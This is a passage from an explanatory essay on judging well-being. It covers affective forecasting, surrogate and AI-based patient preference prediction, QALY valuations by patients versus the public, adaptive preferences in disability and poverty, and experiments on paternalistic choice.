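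Mira also needs to predict her general mood, which is the harder of the two questions. She might predict correctly how she would feel whenever she thought about having gone to music school, but for most of those four years she would be thinking about other things, such as lunch, her friends or a difficult viola passage. Levine and colleagues found that people overestimated the effect of a bad grade on their general mood even when they understood the question. They measured feelings over days, not years. Later work is mixed. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the general claim that people overestimate their feelings "too simple", because some studies have found underestimates and others have found accurate predictions.

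Exaggerated predictions don't always lead to bad choices. *Be optimistic or be cautious?* reports that people often correctly predict whether they will feel good or bad, and even which emotions they will have. If Mira overestimates both the pleasure of a concert and the boredom of a lecture, she will still choose the concert. Exaggeration matters more when she is deciding whether to take a risk. Suppose her happiness would be 6 out of 10 if she skipped an audition that she has an even chance of passing. She expects it to be 8 if she passes and 2 if she fails, which averages 5, so she skips the audition. If it would really be 7 after passing and 5.5 after failing, the average is 6.25 and she should have gone.

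### Asking someone who has already done it

Gilbert's remedy is to ask someone who has had the experience, a method that Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe as disregarding imagination entirely. Gilbert and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested it on 25 women who were each about to have a five-minute speed date. Some of the women saw the man's profile and photograph. The others learned only how much another student had enjoyed meeting him. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then rated it afterwards. The women who had only the other student's report predicted more accurately, with errors about half as large, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. A second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to a peer's evaluation of them, had the same result. Yet three quarters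 of the women in the first experiment believed the profile would have been the better guide.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concludes that you learn more from another person's enjoyment of an experience than from any information about the experience itself. That goes beyond what the experiments tested. A profile and a photograph give little information about a conversation, and the experiments didn't compare a stranger's report with years of knowing the man. They also don't show that a woman who has both the report and the profile should ignore the profile.

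Gilbert thinks the method works because people's reactions are so alike. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 percent. This is a guess, and most of the overlap would presumably come from easy comparisons, such as a good meal against a broken leg. He accepts that the method works badly where reactions vary widely, and gives the example of asking a stranger what your favourite number is.

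A rough calculation shows that a stranger's rating is less useful when people's ratings vary more. Suppose that ratings of a concert typically differ from the average by 10 points out of 100. Two people picked at random will then typically differ by about 14 points (10 times the square root of 2), so if Mira's own forecasts are usually wrong by 20, she should trust the stranger. But suppose that ratings of four years at music school typically differ from the average by 30 points. A stranger's rating would then typically differ from Mira's by about 42, and she would do better to trust her own forecast even if it were usually wrong by 35. Averaging the ratings of a hundred former students would reduce the error to about 30, but averaging more would hardly reduce it further, because Mira's own rating would still differ from the average. To reduce the error more, she would need ratings from people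 who resemble her, such as students who arrived after twelve years of lessons without having fallen in love with the cello.

For her report to be useful, the stranger only had to react much as the next woman would, whereas Mill's competent judges need wide experience and discernment. The person who has the experience is still the final judge in these experiments, because predictions were checked against the woman's own rating of her date.

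### Choosing what one expects to enjoy less

Even a perfect forecast of what Mira would enjoy wouldn't tell us what she would choose. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices, including 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed six. Respondents said which job they would choose and which they thought would make them happier, or more satisfied with their lives.

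The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time, so about one time in six people would choose the option they expected to be worse for their happiness. Disagreement was rare for trivial choices and common for important ones. When students chose between an apple and an orange, only 5 percent of the answers conflicted. When they chose between following a passion and pursuing a more practical career, 35 percent expected to be happier with the passion but would choose the career, and 3 percent did the reverse. (These percentages leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

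Asking the same people both questions may have encouraged some of them to give different answers. The gap between the percentage who chose an option and the percentage who expected it to make them happier averaged 10.8 points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 points when separate groups answered one each. The choices were also hypothetical, so students who picked the better-paid job didn't have to live with less sleep.

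One possible explanation for the gap is that people are making mistakes. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and his colleagues argue that when people choose, they give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to what seem like rational reasons, such as quantities they can compare. Benjamin and colleagues' results partly fit this. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness.

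On the other reading, people want things besides happiness. The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness predicted their choices far better than any other aspect, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped predict them. For the choice between passion and career, expected happiness alone explained 24 percent of the variation in students' choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 37 percent.

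Only 7 percent of the students said that any such conflict in their answers was a mistake. This is weak evidence against Hsee, because people reasoning badly often don't notice, and 23 percent thought they would regret their choice. Some may also have been predicting their own weakness, since in 28 percent of cases what people would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose. But the other aspects still mattered when Benjamin and colleagues left those cases out.

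Calling every conflict a mistake assumes that people should aim at their own happiness, and the survey can't establish that. Benjamin and colleagues take no position on which answer better reveals what people prefer. Even if the second reading is right, the other aims don't all bear on a person's good in the same way. A student who takes the practical career for her parents' sake may be giving up some of her own good, like the friend who gave away the last slice of pizza, but one who takes it because it would give her life a purpose may think she is choosing what is best for herself. If Mira expected to be happier at home but went to the school because she wanted to be good at something difficult, a hedonist would say she had chosen badly, while Hooker might say she had chosen well.

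### Relatives as predictors

Mira can at least tell people what she wants. When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, somebody else must decide, and in many countries the law or medical ethics calls for substituted judgement. As *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, this means working out what the patient would have decided if she were able to, and then doing that. The main alternative is to do what is best for her overall.

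Unconscious patients can't say whether a relative has predicted their wishes correctly. Researchers therefore ask people who can still make their own decisions which treatments they would want in various imagined situations, and separately ask a relative to predict the answers. In one study, the imagined patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and couldn't breathe without a machine. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 such studies. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, these covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them), and more than 90 percent of the scenarios involved life-sustaining treatment. The surrogates were wrong about a third of the time.

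Even this may overstate how well surrogates predict patients' choices. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a 2013 study, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about stroke treatments in four scenarios. In one, the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 96 percent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who refused it. After correction for chance agreement, the surrogates did poorly in all four scenarios.

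When people mispredict what someone else wants, they don't seem to be simply assuming that the other person is like them. Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, asked people to rate how much they valued various goods and health-related items, and to predict a partner's ratings. Older people in long relationships and younger people who hardly knew each other both predicted well, even after the researchers allowed for the predictors' own preferences. Making end-of-life decisions for a partner may be harder. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set aside their own, and that differences in how people feel about risk might explain some of the errors.

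Evidence is mixed on whether surrogates predict a patient's preferences better after discussing them with the patient. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* describes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had done so were more accurate, but *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such conversations made no significant difference. The results may depend on what people say. A husband can't tell from "Don't keep me alive if there's no hope" what to do when a doctor says there is a one in ten chance.

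### Predicting from data, and from the patient's own words

If guessing "yes" every time can predict a patient's wishes better than a wife or brother can, a more careful statistical rule might do better still. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a proposal that Annette Rid and David Wendler made in 2014. They suggested surveying large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health, values and experiences, and which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model, which they called a Patient Preference Predictor, could then estimate what an unconscious patient would probably have chosen, given characteristics such as her age, religion and occupation.

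Critics object that this bases a decision about one person on what people like her tend to want. If most retired Catholic teachers in the survey would want a ventilator, the model might recommend one for a retired Catholic teacher who had hated the idea. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a version meant to avoid this. A large language model, the kind of AI system used in chatbots, would be trained further on material by or about the patient. Her emails or social media posts might then influence the prediction more than her age does.

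The personalised version depends on the patient having written something relevant. Someone who posted every day about gardening and football may have left thousands of pages with no indication of how she felt about ventilators. If she had written clearly about them, her family could read it themselves. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (May 2026) criticises the proposal, which Earp and several of the same colleagues had defended a month earlier in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) reviews the reasons on both sides. These arguments can't establish whether such a model would predict better than a spouse. That would take the same sort of test that relatives have had, along with a comparison against always guessing the most common answer.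 The comparison is needed because a model that had learned only that nearly everyone wants the clot-dissolving drug would score well but be wrong about all five people who refused it.

A deeper objection would apply even to a model that was never wrong, because predicting that a patient would refuse an operation is not the same as the patient refusing it. If Bob were unconscious, his doctor might know exactly what he would say about the feeding tube, but she would have no order to obey because he wouldn't have said it.

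This shows that a prediction doesn't have the authority of a decision, but that is as true of his wife's prediction as of the model's. Since Bob can't decide, the objection gives no reason to prefer a less accurate guess. Other considerations could still matter, such as whom Bob would have wanted to decide. He might have preferred his wife to choose for him, knowing that she would sometimes be wrong, as people trust a friend to order for them in a restaurant. Or he might have signed a form asking his doctors to follow the model, in which case following it would carry out his own decision.

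*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022) interviewed 26 people who had made decisions for patients as surrogates. Twenty-one supported the idea of a tool that predicts patients' preferences, but a common theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, so even a perfect prediction of what the patient would have chosen wouldn't have settled the matter for them.

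All these tests also treat what a healthy or at least competent person says about an imagined condition as the right answer. But that answer may depend on the person's forecast of what living in the condition would be like. If Mr R.'s riding accident had also left him unable to communicate, his wife would have relied on his earlier statement that he would never prefer death to life with his family, and a model trained on his words would probably have produced the same prediction. Those predictions would have kept him on the ventilator, but he could communicate, and he asked his doctors to disconnect it.

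## Whether people who have adapted to a condition judge it better

Mr R. had only just become paralysed when he asked to die. People who have lived with paralysis for years often judge it very differently from people who only imagine it. *Quality of Life Following Spinal Cord Injury* (Gerhart et al., 1994) asked emergency nurses, doctors and technicians how they would feel after a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18 percent thought they would be glad to be alive, whereas 92 percent of a comparison group with such injuries were glad. The comparison group leaves out anyone who had died, including people who had refused treatment, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

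The people with injuries know from experience what life with an injury is like. But they have also had years to get used to it, and people can get used to a bad life. Health economists have to decide whether to believe people with injuries or people without them, because the decision affects which treatments patients get.

### Putting a number on a condition

Economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. They give each year of a person's life a value, where 1 is full health and 0 is being dead, and add up the values. Two years at 0.5 make one QALY, the same as one year in full health.

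Researchers can use a method called the time trade-off to find the value of a condition. A person imagines living with the condition for t years and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If she answers x, the condition's value is x/t, because t years at that value add up to the same total as x years in full health, which has a value of 1. For example, someone who thinks seven healthy years would be as good as ten years with the condition values it at 0.7. People think some conditions are worse than being dead, and those have values below zero.

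Suppose the public values a condition at 0.5 and the people living with it value it at 0.7. One treatment would cure a patient who would otherwise live with the condition for ten years. The cure raises the value of each year to 1, so it is worth 5 QALYs by the public's value and 3 by the patients'. Another treatment extends a patient's life by ten years but doesn't relieve the condition. It is worth 5 QALYs by the public's value and 7 by the patients'.

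If each treatment costs £100,000, both cost £20,000 per QALY with the public's value. With the patients' value, the cure costs about £33,000 per QALY and the life-extending treatment about £14,000. Because patients rate their lives more highly than the public does, using their value makes it harder for them to get the cure and easier to get the life-extending treatment.

### How far patients and the public disagree

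On average, patients and other people disagree less than in this example. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* (Peeters and Stiggelbout, 2010) combined 30 studies that compared patients' valuations with those of other people, mostly members of the public. Patients' values were higher by an average of 0.05 with the time trade-off, which comes to half a QALY over ten years, and by 0.04 with a rating scale. The two groups didn't differ on the standard gamble, which asks what risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health. An earlier paper, *A meta-analysis demonstrates no significant differences between patient and population preferences* (Dolders, Zeegers and colleagues, 2006), combined 33 articles and found no significant difference.

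How much patients' values differ from non-patients' seems to depend a great deal on what the patients are valuing. In most of the time trade-off studies, both groups read a description of a condition, and their values differed by only 0.02. In three studies the patients valued their own health instead, and their values were 0.24 higher than the non-patients'. Three studies are too few to rely on, and Peeters and Stiggelbout draw no practical conclusions from them. But a woman with arthritis might well value a list of symptoms differently from her own life, which also includes her garden and her grandchildren.

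Patients don't always take the more favourable view. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017) reports some evidence that people who have had mental health problems give them lower values than the public does. *Relative importance of the EQ-5D five dimensions among patients with chronic diseases* reports that patients in South Korea, unlike the public there, treated pain, anxiety and depression as more serious than difficulty with washing or everyday activities. This makes sense, because a person can find another way to get dressed, but depression is largely a matter of feeling bad.

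Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. In *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011) suspect that most of it does.

### Reported well-being among disabled people

Researchers can also ask disabled people how their lives are going, without asking them to trade years of life for better health. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people for *The Disability Paradox* (1999). Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent, while almost half gave a less favourable answer. The paradox is that many people report a good quality of life with disabilities that outsiders expect to make life wretched.

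Philip Brickman and colleagues' *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) found that 29 people with paralysis were less happy than a comparison group. They rated their present happiness at 2.96 out of 5 on average, which is above the middle of the scale, while the comparison group rated theirs at 3.82. People often miscite the study as proof that paralysed people are as happy as everybody else.

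People seem to adapt more completely to some conditions than to others. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Jason Riis and colleagues, 2005) compared people with kidney failure who depended on regular dialysis with a group of healthy people. Both groups reported their mood on a handheld computer at random moments for a week. The study found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be. A small study like this could miss a modest difference, and mood isn't the same as satisfaction with life. *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Richard Lucas, 2007) used German and British surveys that had followed the same people from before they became disabled. Their satisfaction with life fell and, on average, recovered very little.

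Outsiders often underestimate how happy disabled people are, but many people who become disabled lose some happiness that they don't get back. This evidence doesn't show that disability makes no difference to well-being, even if well-being is only a matter of how people feel.

### What each group is in a position to know

*Whom should we ask?* (Helgesson, Ernstsson and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 82 articles containing arguments for relying on the judgement of either patients or the public. The most common argument for patients is that they know what the condition is like. The public has only a description, which is always incomplete, and people who read that someone is blind may think about the shock of going blind rather than ordinary life ten years later. They may also overlook what people learn to do. A cyclist who becomes paraplegic might take up wheelchair aerobics. Brazier and colleagues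 mention a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when a questionnaire asked about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling".

People with no experience of a condition can also underestimate serious differences between bad conditions. A healthy person may think that being paralysed on one side is so bad that losing the ability to speak as well would hardly matter. Someone who is already paralysed on one side knows how much she relies on speaking.

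But the public does know something about how health conditions affect people's lives. *Are preferences over health states informed?* compared the public's expectations of how six conditions affect five aspects of life with patients' reports. Across the five aspects, the public and patients ranked the conditions differently in 8 of 75 pairwise comparisons. Many of these comparisons were easy because one condition was at least as good as the other in every respect. Excluding those, the rankings differed in 8 of 35.

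Another argument against relying on patients is that they may misjudge their own condition. Some find it hard to admit how ill they are. Others forget what full health was like, which matters because the time trade-off asks them to compare their condition with full health. Someone who has had lung disease for thirty years may find health as hard to imagine as a healthy person finds lung disease. Patients may also use the rating scale differently. If a woman of eighty rates her health as "good" because she is doing well for her age, a researcher shouldn't conclude that she has as little pain as a woman of thirty who gives the same rating.

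The people who are most ill are also hard to survey. In a Swedish study that asked 46,169 people about their own health, only 0.1 percent reported the worst level of mobility. People well enough to complete a survey may not be typical of those with a severe condition, and those who have coped best may be the most willing to take part.

Helgesson and colleagues conclude that patients are probably more accurate judges of a condition than the public, because they are better informed about it. They point out that when patients rate life with their condition as better than the public does, they weaken their own case for a cure, which counts against the worry that patients exaggerate to get treatment. They also reject the argument that taxpayers should choose because they pay, since paying for treatment doesn't make someone a better judge of what an illness is like.

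This is convincing about the condition itself, but a value of 0.7 is relative to full health, and Mill would have asked people who know both. Dylan Smith and colleagues did so in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006). A colostomy is an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag, and surgeons can sometimes reverse it. In time trade-offs, people who had a colostomy valued life with one much more highly than the general public did, but people who used to have one gave it about the same value as the public did. Perhaps the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or perhaps the current patients were making the best of things. Both groups had lived with and without a colostomy, but their answers seemed to depend on which life they were living at the time.

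### Whose values NICE uses

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses the public's valuations of health when it decides whether treatments are good enough value for the National Health Service. Patients fill in a questionnaire about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. A formula based on the public's preferences turns their answers into a score for how good or bad their health is. Sweden's agency for pricing medicines prefers valuations by people who have the condition.

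NICE adopted a new set of values on 27 August 2026, as *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) reports. The values are still based on the judgements of the same kind of people. Researchers produced the new set from time trade-off interviews with 1,200 adults across the United Kingdom (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026, *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*). The old values came from interviews in the early 1990s.

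The effects resemble those in the example of the two treatments. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the effect of applying the new values to 39 past decisions. In every case, patients' expected total QALYs rose, both with and without the new medicine. Cancer medicines became better value, with a median fall of 12 percent in their cost per extra QALY. For medicines that relieved other conditions without extending life, such as treatments for migraine and ulcerative colitis, the median cost per extra QALY rose by 59 percent. In *Modular update* (2026), its assessment of the effects on equality, NICE accepts that the change is likely to disadvantage some disabled people. That is a reason for committees to take care, but it doesn't show that the new values are less accurate than the old ones.

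### Sour grapes

Many economists object to patients' valuations because they think adaptation can distort a person's judgement. The best-known account of how this happens is Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox isn't frustrated, because he no longer wants the grapes. But he doesn't want them only because he can't have them, so it would be strange to treat his not wanting them as evidence that he has no use for them.

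An adaptive preference is one that a person has because she has few options or has grown used to a bad condition. Elster was interested in preferences that adjust without the person noticing. He contrasted this with learning and with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have, as the Stoics recommended. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. If she prefers it because she has learned what city life offers, she should still prefer it after she moves back. If she soon prefers the village again, her preference was probably just adapting to where she lived.

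The valuations of colostomies look more like the second case. People seem to think better of the condition while they have it and worse of it once it is gone. But this is no reason to believe former patients over current ones, because the former patients' opinion may also have changed with their health. A healthy person's dread of disability may likewise depend on her health, since it developed while she was healthy.

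A preference isn't discredited just because it began with a lack of options. A man might take up wheelchair basketball only because he can no longer run, and come to love it more than he ever loved running. Most people have some preferences of this kind. Someone who couldn't get into medical school may become a devoted teacher, and it would be insulting to tell her after twenty years that she doesn't really like teaching.

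### The widows of Singur

Amartya Sen has argued that people in lasting poverty may stop complaining, and even stop wanting what they can't get. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cited a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, taken the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5 percent of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Sen thought the widows rated their health better because they had come to regard poor health as normal for them, not because they were healthier than the widowers.

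The survey answers can't establish this without a medical examination. The widows may also have known they were unwell but not wanted to tell a stranger. Sen gave a better example in *Health: Perception Versus Observation* (2002). Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state and by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar had poor health services, shorter lives and very little reported illness. People in Kerala had more schooling and more contact with doctors, so they were probably better at recognising illness. Life expectancy is a check that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own health.

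A woman in Bihar who says she is well when she has untreated anaemia is making a factual mistake that a blood test can reveal. A dialysis patient who says her life is going well hasn't overlooked her illness, and may know her test results by heart, so Sen's examples give no reason to dismiss what she says.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum described women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who were badly malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't consider their situation unhealthy until a government programme brought them together to talk about it, and then they began to demand improvements. Nussbaum argued that a government guided by people's satisfaction would have had no reason to help these women. She also thought it significant that people who gain things like literacy and good health rarely want to give them up.

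This last point is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on Nussbaum's opinion of the women's lives. Women who have clean water want to keep it, and women who have never had it want it once they learn that they could. They were content without it only when they didn't know that anything better was possible. There is often no such agreement about disability. Many disabled people would welcome a cure, but others know that one exists and don't want it. Some deaf people, for example, decline devices that would give them a degree of hearing.

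### Making the best of bad options

Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) warns development workers against assuming that deprived women have damaged minds. A woman who lets her husband and sons eat first may do so because she knows that if she complained, her husband would throw her out and she would lose her children, not because she is unaware of her hunger or believes she deserves less. Her choice is then sensible given her terrible options, and she needs better options more than consciousness-raising. Even a woman who does think women should be subservient may have good judgement about her friends, her work and her religion.

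Khader reserves the term "inappropriately adaptive" for preferences that are inconsistent with people's basic flourishing, that they formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that they would probably change if they had better conditions and a chance to reflect. The last requirement gives the person whose preferences are in question a say. An outsider who thinks that Savita's values are adaptive has to predict that Savita would come to agree, and could be wrong. But Khader still has to rely on some view of what is good for people, because her definition depends on an account of basic flourishing.

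The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that dismissing preferences as adaptive is particularly dangerous when the subject is disability. In *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009) and *The Minority Body* (2016), she argues that people too readily explain away what disabled people say. If a wheelchair user says she is happy as she is, others call her preference adaptive because they already believe disability is bad for her. They would not treat other minorities this way. A gay man in a hostile town might have had an easier life if he were straight, yet most people would believe him if he said he was glad to be gay. On Barnes's view, a physical disability makes a person different without in itself making her worse off, and stairs, employers and other people's attitudes cause much of the hardship that comes with it.

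Barnes is right that disagreeing with the majority isn't a sign of distorted judgement, but it is less clear that disabled people's testimony supports her own view. Someone can truthfully say that her life is excellent and still have lost something, as a happy widow has. And if we should believe disabled people who are content, we should also believe those who say that their condition itself is a misery, as people often do when they have constant pain that no ramp or change in the law would stop.

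Whether people who have adapted to a condition judge it better depends partly on how they adapted. Someone who values her condition highly because she has learned to do things that healthy people can't imagine her doing judges it better than they do, but someone who has convinced herself that a treatable condition can't be treated judges it worse. Lowered expectations are harder to assess. A pianist with damaged hands who stops hoping to perform might be giving in to despair or being realistic, depending partly on whether she could have performed again.

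### Becoming a different judge

A person who adapts by acquiring new aims judges her condition by what she now cares about. She hasn't necessarily learned anything or deceived herself. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about decisions that change what a person cares about. Paul imagines that you can become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they tell you that it is wonderful but that you can't understand what it is like until you are one. Becoming a vampire would teach you something you couldn't learn any other way, and would also change what you want.

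Paul thinks having a first child is similar. People are supposed to decide by imagining what each future would be like for them and choosing the one they prefer. According to Paul, a childless person can't do this, because she can't know what it will be like to have her own child. Sobel had raised a similar problem for an advisor who must compare whole lives. Asking parents may not help, even if nearly all of them are glad they had children, because they judge by preferences that parenthood gave them. Paul suggests the childless person should instead ask whether she wants to find out who she would become.

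That is reasonable advice for someone who expects to be content either way. It would be of little use to Mr R., who isn't curious about who he would become. Paul may also underestimate how much you can learn from testimony. If almost every vampire is happy, you have good evidence that you would be happy as one too. But the vampires can't tell you how much the happiness of a creature with such different preferences should matter to you now.

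Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher choosing between a post at Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, who would come to prefer whichever life he chose. If his actual preferences determine which life is better, Oxford is better for him only if he goes there, so he would need to know which life he will choose before he could work out which he should choose. Bykvist proposes that each possible self should judge only the life it leads, so the fiddler's opinion of Oxford wouldn't count. Shogenji later used the same rule.

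Bykvist argues that a condition can be worse for a person even if she would prefer it whether or not she was in it. To illustrate this with his numbers and an invented story, suppose a healthy woman is indifferent to her life, rating it 0, and would rate life with a certain illness at −2. If she were ill, she would rate her life at 6, perhaps because the illness had brought her closer to her family, but she would rate being healthy at 8. She would therefore prefer to be healthy in either case. By Bykvist's rule, the illness is still better for her, because she would like her life if she were ill and be indifferent to it if she were healthy.

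It is hard to believe that curing this woman would harm her if she would ask for the cure beforehand and not regret it afterwards. Bykvist could reply that she would ask for it only because she expected to enjoy being healthy, and that she might change her mind if she knew how little she would care about her life. This would be true of many people. But he accepts that some attitudes don't depend on whether they will last. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in the future even if she will have stopped caring about it by then. If the woman values health in that way, she would still ask for the cure.

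Applied to medicine, Bykvist's rule counts against both ways of using the time trade-off. Healthy people and patients each compare two lives from their own position, so each group judges one life that it doesn't lead. Asking each group how much they like their own lives, then comparing the answers, would be closer to his proposal. But, as with Mira's ratings of music and games, the two groups may not be using the same scale.

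Applying the rule also requires first deciding which attitudes count. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes are already rational, autonomous and authentic, so he doesn't say whether Savita's approval of her own life should count. If it does, and another woman is horrified at the thought of living like Savita, her horror is irrelevant to how good that life would be for her once she had come to approve of it. Bykvist also assumes that a person has an attitude to her life as a whole. The man in Nagel's example, whose brain injury left him with the mind of a contented infant, presumably has no such attitude, so the rule doesn't determine whether his life is now good for him.

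## Whose values a standard for many people should serve

Bykvist's rule is to judge each life by the attitudes of the person who lives it. NICE can't do that when it decides whether a medicine is good value for money, because it needs one set of values for everyone who might take it. A council that can afford only one new building has the same difficulty, and so does a school that writes one timetable for all its pupils. People care about different things, so a standard that is right on average can still be wrong for many of them.

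### A hundred people and one building

Suppose a hundred people live in a village, and only companionship and achievement are good for them. For 60 of them, each unit of companionship adds 0.7 to their well-being and each unit of achievement adds 0.3. For the other 40, it is the other way round. The council can build a social club, which would give everyone 10 units of companionship, or a workshop, which would give everyone 10 units of achievement.

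The council might average the residents' weights, which gives companionship 0.54 (60 percent of 0.7 plus 40 percent of 0.3) and achievement 0.46, though no resident has those weights. The council would then build the club. The 60 residents who favour companionship would get 7 each, and the 40 who favour achievement would get 3 each instead of the 7 they would have got from the workshop.

Or the council might ask a panel of distinguished outsiders, who give companionship a weight of 0.2 and achievement 0.8. By their standard, the workshop is worth 8 to every resident and the club 2, so the panel chooses the workshop. The 60 then get 3 each by their own weights.

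| What the council does | Each of the 60 gets | Each of the 40 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the club | 7 | 3 | 540 |
| Builds the workshop | 3 | 7 | 460 |
| Spends half on each | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Lets each person choose | 7 | 7 | 700 |

Mira also has to weigh companionship against achievement in her own life, but if she gives up evenings with her friends to practise, she at least gets the achievement herself. When the council builds the club, the 40 go without so that the 60 can have more. Rawls complained that utilitarians treat these two cases alike, and so ignore that in the second the people who lose are not the people who gain. Someone who shares his worry might prefer to spend half the money on each building. The total is lower than with the club alone, but nobody gets less than 5.

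The well-being figures in the table are correct only if the residents' weights correctly measure their own good. On the general-human view, the panel's weights could be the correct ones instead. If achievement were worth 0.8 to everyone, the workshop would give the 60 a well-being of 8 each, whatever they thought of it. The panel would need a good argument for this, since it means that most of the residents are wrong about their own good.

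Letting each person choose does better than any single standard if the council can supply the two goods separately, for example by giving everyone a voucher for either evening classes or club membership. Each resident then uses her own weights, and the council doesn't need to know them. She also has to choose well, which the own-choice view assumes she will. But residents can't each choose their own street lighting or air, and some goods depend on what other people choose. If the 40 spend their evenings in the workshop, the club will be emptier. If it then provides only 6 units of companionship instead of 10, the 60 get 4.2 each and the total falls to 532, slightly less than if everyone had been given the club.

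### People who decide for others

The panel's weights were invented, but people who decide for others do tend to favour what they would want themselves. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, had 303 people in Cologne decide which options someone else could choose from. Each option paid one sum that day and another six months later. On one menu, the chooser could get €15 later, or €2 that day and €9 later, or €4 that day and €2 later, so taking more money that day meant getting less overall. The deciders could remove one or two of the three options. They could also send the chooser a message or mark an option as inadvisable, so they could express an opinion without removing anything. Their own pay didn't depend on what they removed.

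Deciders removed the least patient option 32.7 percent of the time and the most patient option 5.1 percent of the time. About 38 percent of them never removed anything. When deciders restricted the menu, they said 65 percent of the time that the smaller menu was better for the chooser, and 26 percent of the time that it was worse. One explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself."

A decider who uses herself as a guide might remove the options she wishes she could resist, so that people who regret their own impatience would be the strictest. Or she might hold others to her own ideals, so that patient people would be the strictest. To find out which, Ambuehl and colleagues had asked the deciders a few days earlier to choose for themselves between smaller sums soon and larger sums later. The patient ones were stricter. Among deciders who sometimes removed options, the most patient let the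 chooser take about €1 less on the day than the least patient did, a fifth of the largest possible difference. When every decider had to pick a single option for the chooser, the gap was about €1.65, and people who had never removed an option showed much the same pattern as everyone else.

The deciders did pay some attention to what choosers wanted. They were more lenient with a chooser who said he was impatient and happy about it than with one who was impatient and often regretted his decisions. But they also assumed that other people were like them. The least patient deciders expected unrestricted choosers to take about €1.30 more on the day than the most patient deciders expected. Patient deciders were therefore more likely to underestimate how many people their restrictions would affect. Of the most patient quarter of those who sometimes removed options, 29.5 percent did so, compared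 with 9 percent of the least patient quarter. (On average, deciders overestimated it. They expected to affect 9.5 percent of choosers and would really have affected 5.6 percent.)

These were small sums in a laboratory, though the participants' opinions about real policies followed a similar pattern. Lighter drinkers, for instance, were more in favour of raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction. The patient deciders may still have been right, since fifteen euros is more than six and a chooser who waits may well be glad that he did. But the deciders who favoured waiting were disproportionately people who found it easy themselves.

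In two experiments with 300 and 600 deciders, Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, tested whether deciders interfere less when the people they decide for know more. The chooser could have €15 for certain or a lottery ticket with an 80 percent chance of €20 and otherwise nothing. The decider knew the odds and could leave the decision to the chooser or impose an option. In the first experiment, the chooser saw between zero and a thousand sample draws, or learned the exact odds, and deciders interfered less the more he knew. In the second, 22 percent imposed an option when the chooser didn't know the odds, but only about 8 percent did when he knew them. Most deciders seem to have agreed with Mill that a man who knows the bridge is unsafe may cross it.

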